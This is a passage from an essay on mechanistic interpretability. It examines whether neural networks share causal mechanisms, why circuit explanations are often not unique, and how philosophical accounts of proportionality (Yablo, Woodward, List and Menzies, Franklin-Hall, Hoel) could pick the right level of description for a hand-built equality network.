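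On the Mary and John task, earlier work had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of different sizes. The scores agreed with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But the method compares activations and doesn't test whether matching interventions have matching effects, so a high score is indirect evidence that two networks share a causal model.

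### When a hard task leaves few solutions

Some theoretical results suggest that the ways networks can differ may be more limited than these examples imply. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, distinguish two ways layers can match. In weak alignment, a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, the individual neurons match, apart from their order and scale.

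In ReLU networks, weak alignment in two adjacent layers provably forces strong alignment in the earlier one, provided the task uses every neuron in that layer. A neuron counts as used if its input takes both positive and negative values and later neurons receive its output. The result holds because ReLU creates a bend at the point where a neuron switches on. A linear map can't remove or move a bend, so the two networks' neurons must switch on at the same points.

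A second theorem assumes weak alignment only in the final layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron is redundant, the earlier layers are strongly aligned too, except for a set of weights that has probability zero if weights are picked at random. Yamins and Nayebi call a task hard if a network needs many neurons to do it, and they conclude that minimal solutions to hard tasks must be very similar.

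Under these conditions, different networks would hardly count as different realizations. But training doesn't set weights at random, and nobody knows how close trained networks are to minimal. In transformers, the theory predicts strong alignment inside the MLPs and attention layers but only weak alignment in the residual stream, where researchers often search for variables. The first theorem also doesn't cover the second hidden layer of the hand-built network. Two neurons in that layer hold d1 and d2, which are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the task doesn't use those neurons in the sense the theorem requires.

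### Several algorithms for one network

Even a single network can fit more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) investigates this in feedforward networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks are trained on Boolean functions, which take and return only 0s and 1s. The paper applies two strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interprets its components as logic gates. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network whose activations match the algorithm's variables under interventions.

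Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the network's behavior, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the intervention test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

The hand-built network shows how this happens. Call the neurons in its second hidden layer G1 to G4, where G1 is ReLU(d1 − d2), G2 is ReLU(d2 − d1), and G3 and G4 hold d1 and d2. The network has eight hidden neurons, so there are 256 ways to choose which to delete by setting them permanently to 0. Four of these choices give the right answer on all 16 binary inputs: deleting nothing, deleting G3, deleting G4, and deleting both G3 and G4.

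Three algorithms are worth comparing:

| Algorithm | Where its variables are | Fits the full network | Fits without G3 and G4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the relations in the two pairs | H1 and H2; H3 and H4 | yes | yes |
| Count the unequal pairs and answer "match" if the count is even | H1 to H4 together | yes | yes |
| Answer "no match" if only the first pair is unequal, or only the second | G1; G2 | no | yes |

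The third algorithm fails in the full network when we copy G1 from the input 1, 0, 0, 0 into a run on 1, 0, 1, 0. The algorithm predicts "no match", but G3 and G4 are both 1, so the total before the last ReLU is 1 − 1.98 and the network outputs "match". Without G3 and G4, the total is 1 and the prediction is correct.

So deleting neurons that a network doesn't need to answer correctly can change which algorithms fit it. This matters for any method that looks for a circuit before interpreting it. It also raises doubt about the method for comparing networks, which assumes that changing unneeded components doesn't change the algorithm. That assumption is safer if researchers check the components under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

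### Must there be one right description?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. If understanding a network requires a unique explanation, researchers need stricter criteria. If the aim is to predict and control the network, several explanations may be acceptable as long as each does this well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* is closer to the second response, since it accepts that interpretations depend on a chosen level of detail and so will not be unique.

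The table suggests that requiring a unique description is too strict. Comparing the relations and counting the unequal pairs are both correct descriptions of the full network. They are compatible because the number of unequal pairs follows from B1 and B2, and a single longer model could include all three variables. A criterion that allowed only one of them would exclude a description that makes no false predictions.

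But this doesn't make every successful description acceptable. The first and third algorithms differ in what they imply about overwriting G1 alone in the full network. The first assigns G1 to no variable, so it implies nothing about the result. The third implies a specific result, which is wrong. A researcher who had tested only the reduced network would have missed this error.

Two descriptions can therefore both be true of a network if neither makes a false prediction about interventions on the same, unaltered network. This standard works only if the interventions are fixed independently of the descriptions. With unrestricted alignment maps, researchers can choose different interventions for each description to make its predictions succeed, and the two descriptions never have to be tested on the same interventions.

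## Choosing among consistent descriptions by proportionality

The consistency condition never excludes a description for being too detailed. The hand-built network satisfies the condition as a description of itself, since we can pair every intervention on its neurons with itself. On inputs of 0 and 1, the equality circuit also satisfies it, and so does counting the unequal pairs. Some philosophers would choose among such descriptions by proportionality, which requires the description of a cause to include all and only the detail that makes a difference to the effect.

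### Scarlet, red and colored

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets, of any shade. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "It pecked because the target was colored" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. "It pecked because the target was red" has the right amount of detail.

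Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

- It screens off every more specific description of the same state.
- No less specific description of the same state screens it off.

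Red screens off scarlet, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been another shade of red. It would not have pecked if the target had been some other color, so colored doesn't screen off red.

The comparison covers only descriptions of the same state. Yablo considers a stricter principle, which requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and be screened off by none, but rejects it as absurdly demanding. In the hand-built network, this principle would disqualify B1 because the second hidden layer screens off B1. If we hold that layer at its current values, changing H1 and H2 no longer affects the output. The principle would also disqualify any other cause that works through intermediate steps.

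### Woodward's version

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) starts from the minimal criterion that X causes Y if at least one intervention that changes X also changes Y. "Scarlet or not" meets this criterion, because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. So Woodward accepts that the scarlet color caused the pigeon to peck, but considers this a worse explanation than one that mentions red.

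A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, such as that any colored target makes the pigeon peck. It can also leave out a dependence that does exist, as the claim about scarlet does by omitting the other shades of red. Woodward's criterion is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on.

Woodward uses a second idea, conditional irrelevance, to explain when a coarse description leaves out nothing important. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them can change the effect in general, but not once the high-level variables are fixed. For example, changing a target's shade affects the pecking if the target goes from red to blue, but not if it stays red.

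Conditional irrelevance is a property of the system, and many systems lack it. Woodward cites the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that if large-scale behavior were sensitive to every microscopic detail, an engineer would have to model a bulldozer's quarks. In a gas, once we fix quantities such as temperature, nearly all further variation in the molecules' positions and speeds has no effect on the gas's large-scale behavior.

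### Compared with the condition on realizers

Conditional irrelevance is close to the requirement that all realizers of a high-level value have the same effect. Total cholesterol fails both tests, while B1 passes both on inputs of 0 and 1.

However, the consistency condition covers every other variable in the high-level model, while Woodward considers one chosen effect at a time. So a variable can be suitable for explaining one effect but not another.

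Woodward also requires the high-level variable to make a difference. Suppose we add copies of H3 and H4 to the circuit, give them outgoing weights of zero, and define a variable "second pair same" on the copies. This variable passes the consistency condition because all its realizers have the same null effect on the other variables, but it explains nothing about the output.

The two approaches also treat gaps differently. Because a state map can be partial, we could define a version of B1 for the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) of H1 and H2 but not for (0, 1). This version still meets the consistency condition wherever the maps apply. By Woodward's criterion it is worse than the original B1, because it leaves out what happens in (0, 1).

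The versions of proportionality disagree about excess detail. Yablo's conditions exclude the full state of H1 and H2 as a cause of the answer, just as they exclude scarlet as a cause of the pigeon's pecking, but Woodward's criterion excludes neither. Suppose a variable records the exact shade of the target, and a rule lists which shades make the pigeon peck. Woodward concedes that this represents the dependence as well as "red or not" does, though less economically. Conditional irrelevance permits the coarser variable but doesn't require it.

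Woodward adds that the criterion applies only to explanations someone can produce. Particle physics may determine how the stock market moves, but nobody can derive the movements from it. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity.

This consideration has less force for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can write out the whole calculation. Woodward allows that a derivation can count as an explanation even if no human can follow it. By this standard, a complete record of the network's arithmetic seems to explain its answer as well as the circuit does, and the case for the circuit rests on the circuit being shorter and easier to understand.

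### From the answer to the exact output

The right amount of detail depends on the effect. Suppose the objects in the equality task are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and we keep the two objects in the second pair equal. Then d2 is 0, and the hand-built network's output is

Y = d1 − 0.99 × d1 = 0.01 × d1

The answer is "match" if Y is 0 and "no match" otherwise. H1 and H2 have seven possible states: (0, 0) for equal objects, three states in which the first object is larger, and three in which the second is larger. The table compares four ways to describe them.

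| Description of the first pair | Number of values | Does it determine the answer? | Does it determine Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state of H1 and H2 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Size of the difference | 4 | yes | yes |
| Same or different | 2 | yes | no |
| At most 1 apart, or further | 2 | no | no |

On the input 2, 0, 1, 1, the state of H1 and H2 is (2, 0), Y is 0.02 and the answer is "no match". If we want to explain the answer, "different" corresponds to red and the full state corresponds to scarlet. The last description, "at most 1 apart", is too coarse because it includes both equal objects, which give "match", and objects that differ by 1, which give "no match".

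Now suppose we want to explain the exact output. In a trained network, this would be the logit, the score the network gives an answer before turning scores into probabilities. "Different" is no longer enough, because it is compatible with outputs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The full state still has too much detail, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 0.02. The proportional description is the size of the difference.

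*Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's account to cover this kind of partial autonomy, in which some low-level details matter and others do not.

How much "same or different" determines also depends on the input domain. When the objects can only be 0 or 1, it determines the exact output, because a difference can only have one size. When both pairs vary and the numbers are large, it doesn't even determine the answer, because the network fails once one difference is more than 199 times the other.

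A researcher who measures how swaps affect the logit may therefore need a more detailed variable than a researcher who looks only at answers. Replacing (2, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged but halves the output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would count this swap as a success for "same or different", but comparing exact outputs would show that this variable omits detail that affects the output.

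A description of a cause can also be proportional without describing what the network stores. In their 2023 paper on distributed alignment search, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that seemed to carry the relation between two words but apparently carried each word's identity instead. The relation may still be the proportional explanation of BERT's answer, if word pairs with the same relation have the same effect on it. But someone who wants to know what BERT represents needs the more detailed description.

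### When a high-level cause excludes its realizer

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, make proportionality part of what it means to be a cause. On their definition, F causes G if two things are true:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

They test each conditional in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and only doses of 150 or more work. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because 100 milligrams would not have worked. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because the patient might have taken 200 and recovered anyway. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions, so it describes the cause.

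List and Menzies use this definition to answer the exclusion argument, according to which a brain state leaves nothing for a decision to cause. In one of their examples, researchers used recordings of neurons in monkeys' brains to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many firing patterns can realize the same intention, and the monkey would have made the same movement if its neurons had fired in a slightly different one of these patterns. The particular pattern therefore fails the second condition, and the intention is the cause. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the high-level cause excludes the low-level one.

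Their results depend on what would happen if the realizer changed:

- The high-level state excludes its realizer if it meets both conditions and the effect would still occur in at least some of the most similar situations where it has a different realizer.
- Both count as causes if the high-level state meets both conditions but the effect would disappear in every such situation.
- The realizer excludes the high-level state if only the realizer meets both conditions. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, for example, red is not a cause of its pecking.

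The second case is possible because a high-level cause has to guarantee its effect only in the most similar situations. If the state has the same realizer in all of these, it can meet both conditions even though a more unusual realizer would not produce the effect.

In the network, the state (2, 0) gave the answer "no match". If the most similar alternatives are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the answer would have been the same, so "different" excludes (2, 0) as a cause. If the most similar alternative is (0, 0), the answer would have changed, so both "different" and (2, 0) count as causes. List and Menzies say that the standard of similarity can vary with context, and that psychologists and other scientists usually expect a causal relation to survive a change of realizer. For a network, we would have to decide which alternative states to consider, much as a researcher chooses the sources for a swap.

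Kim would reject this definition because he thinks of causation as production, which he considers stronger than difference-making. On that view, the neurons' state might be the real cause because the later layers compute the output from it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly. If production just means being sufficient for an effect, then a man's taking contraceptive pills causes him not to become pregnant, even though he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

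### Deciding causes or ranking explanations

Philosophers who see a point in proportionality still disagree about whether a cause must be proportional. Shapiro and Sober (2012) argue that it need not be. In their example, which Woodward discusses, a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, that value was not necessary for Y to be 6, since 22 would have had the same result. But it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

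Woodward agrees, and admits that an earlier version of his criterion had a similar problem because it required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. The new version requires only that the explanation represent the dependence accurately, even if several values of the cause have the same effect.

Others object to how List and Menzies use the requirement. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* calls the demand for proportional causes a bug and argues that proportionality cannot defend mental causes against the exclusion argument. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work.

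If proportionality only ranks explanations, these objections matter less. In *Proportionality* (2021), a post on the Brains Blog, Woodward describes it as a desirable feature that true causal claims can have to a greater or lesser extent. This view also fits the network better. Replacing (2, 0) with (0, 0) changes the answer from "no match" to "match", so it would be strange to say that (2, 0) didn't cause the answer. We can say that it did, and that "different" explains the answer with less unnecessary detail.

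Some critics go further and argue that proportionality is only a matter of how people use language. According to The Brains Blog, Bontly (2005) holds that it comes from general features of conversation, not from causation itself. There is little evidence about how much people's causal judgments depend on proportionality. Woodward knows of one set of experiments, by Lien and Cheng (2000), in which similar considerations strongly influenced people's judgments.

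Which description is proportional depends partly on people's interests, since someone has to choose whether to explain the network's answer or its exact output. But once they have chosen, the network's weights and inputs determine which details make a difference.

### Gerrymandered variables

Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality cannot identify the right level because interventionists allow almost anything to be a variable. Suppose a car crashes while taking a bend at 50 miles per hour, and would not have crashed at 30 or less. We could explain the crash with a variable for whether the car was going faster than 30. But we could also use a variable whose only values are 50 and 20. The car crashes at 50 and not at 20, so cause and effect match perfectly.

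The same trick works for the pigeon with a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. That variable satisfied Woodward's earlier criterion, which considered each variable separately. He replies by comparing variables. "Red or not" also covers crimson and blue targets, so it represents more of what the pecking depends on.

One could also require a variable's values to cover all the possibilities. Franklin-Hall argues that this makes explanations much too general. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain with electricity. Then we could define a variable that is true if the target is red or someone does either of these things. This variable covers more of the ways to make the pigeon peck than "red or not" does, but is less informative about what happened. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

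The equality network has a similar variable. Let M be 1 if the states of H1 to H4 stand for matching relations, and 0 otherwise. On inputs of 0 and 1, M determines the answer, and once we fix M, no other detail of those four neurons affects the answer. But citing M hardly explains the answer, since it amounts to saying that the network answered "match" because its first hidden layer was in a state that leads to "match".

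Woodward replies that the pigeon's color variable, the tickling and the electrical stimulation are distinct, because every combination of their values is possible. We can also interfere with one without affecting the others. For example, a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red targets but not to tickling. A single variable combining all three cannot represent this.

The reply also applies to M. Suppose M is 1 and we set the first pair to "same". The answer doesn't change if both pairs were already the same, but it becomes "no match" if both were different. We can predict which will happen from B1 and B2, but not from M alone.

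However, this reply doesn't determine which distinct variables to use. The second equality circuit had variables D1, for whether the first pair is the same, and D2, for whether the relations match. All four combinations of D1 and D2 are possible, as with B1 and B2. Choosing between the two pairs of variables requires a view about which operations count as interventions on a single variable, and an alignment map can change which ones count. Franklin-Hall's diagnosis that interventionists need stricter limits on variables therefore applies to neural networks too. Proportionality can help us choose how finely to divide the states of H1 and H2, but only after we have decided to treat those neurons as a unit.

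### Measuring the right level

If proportionality comes in degrees, one might hope to measure it. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* examines ways to quantify proportionality and the related notion of specificity, drawing on work by Griffiths and colleagues (2015). Another measure is Erik Hoel's effective information, which scores a causal description as follows:

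1. Set the cause to each of its possible values equally often.
2. Record the effect each time.
3. Calculate how much information, in bits, the value of the cause gives about the effect.

Hoel uses the measure to compare descriptions of a whole system, and argues that a coarse description can score higher than a detailed one. He makes the descriptions of cause and effect coarser together, but for the equality network it is simpler to keep the effect fixed and vary only the description of the cause. The table gives the scores for objects from 0 to 3, with the second pair equal. When a value has several realizers, each occurs equally often.

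| Description of the first pair | Information about the answer | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full state of H1 and H2 | 0.59 bits | 1.95 bits |
| Size of the difference | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Same or different | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| At most 1 apart, or further | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |

The proportional descriptions score highest. They are "same or different" for the answer and the size of the difference for the exact output. The full state scores only 0.59 bits for the answer because six of its seven values give "no match". Someone could usually guess the answer without knowing the state, so learning the state adds little information.

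Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that this way of setting the cause comes from outside the system. Nothing in the network requires its seven states to occur equally often. If we instead used (0, 0) half the time and divided the rest equally among the other six states, the full state would also score 1 bit for the answer. "Same or different" would then lose its advantage, although the network had not changed.

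They also object that averaging over realizers can hide ambiguous interventions, as with total cholesterol. Suppose the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 99. H1 and H2 then have 199 possible states, and the full state's score for the answer falls to 0.05 bits. The variable "at most 1 apart, or further" still scores 0.19 bits. It groups equal objects with unequal ones, so setting it to "at most 1 apart" has no single effect on the answer. Yet the measure now ranks it above the full state, which always predicts the answer correctly.

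Their third objection is that the order of simplification can matter. Dropping an intermediate variable and then making the description coarser may give a different causal model from making the description coarser first and then dropping the variable.

We could avoid the ambiguity by scoring only descriptions that pass the consistency condition. The scores would still depend on how often we set each state, so a higher score would be a reason to prefer a description only if we could justify those frequencies.
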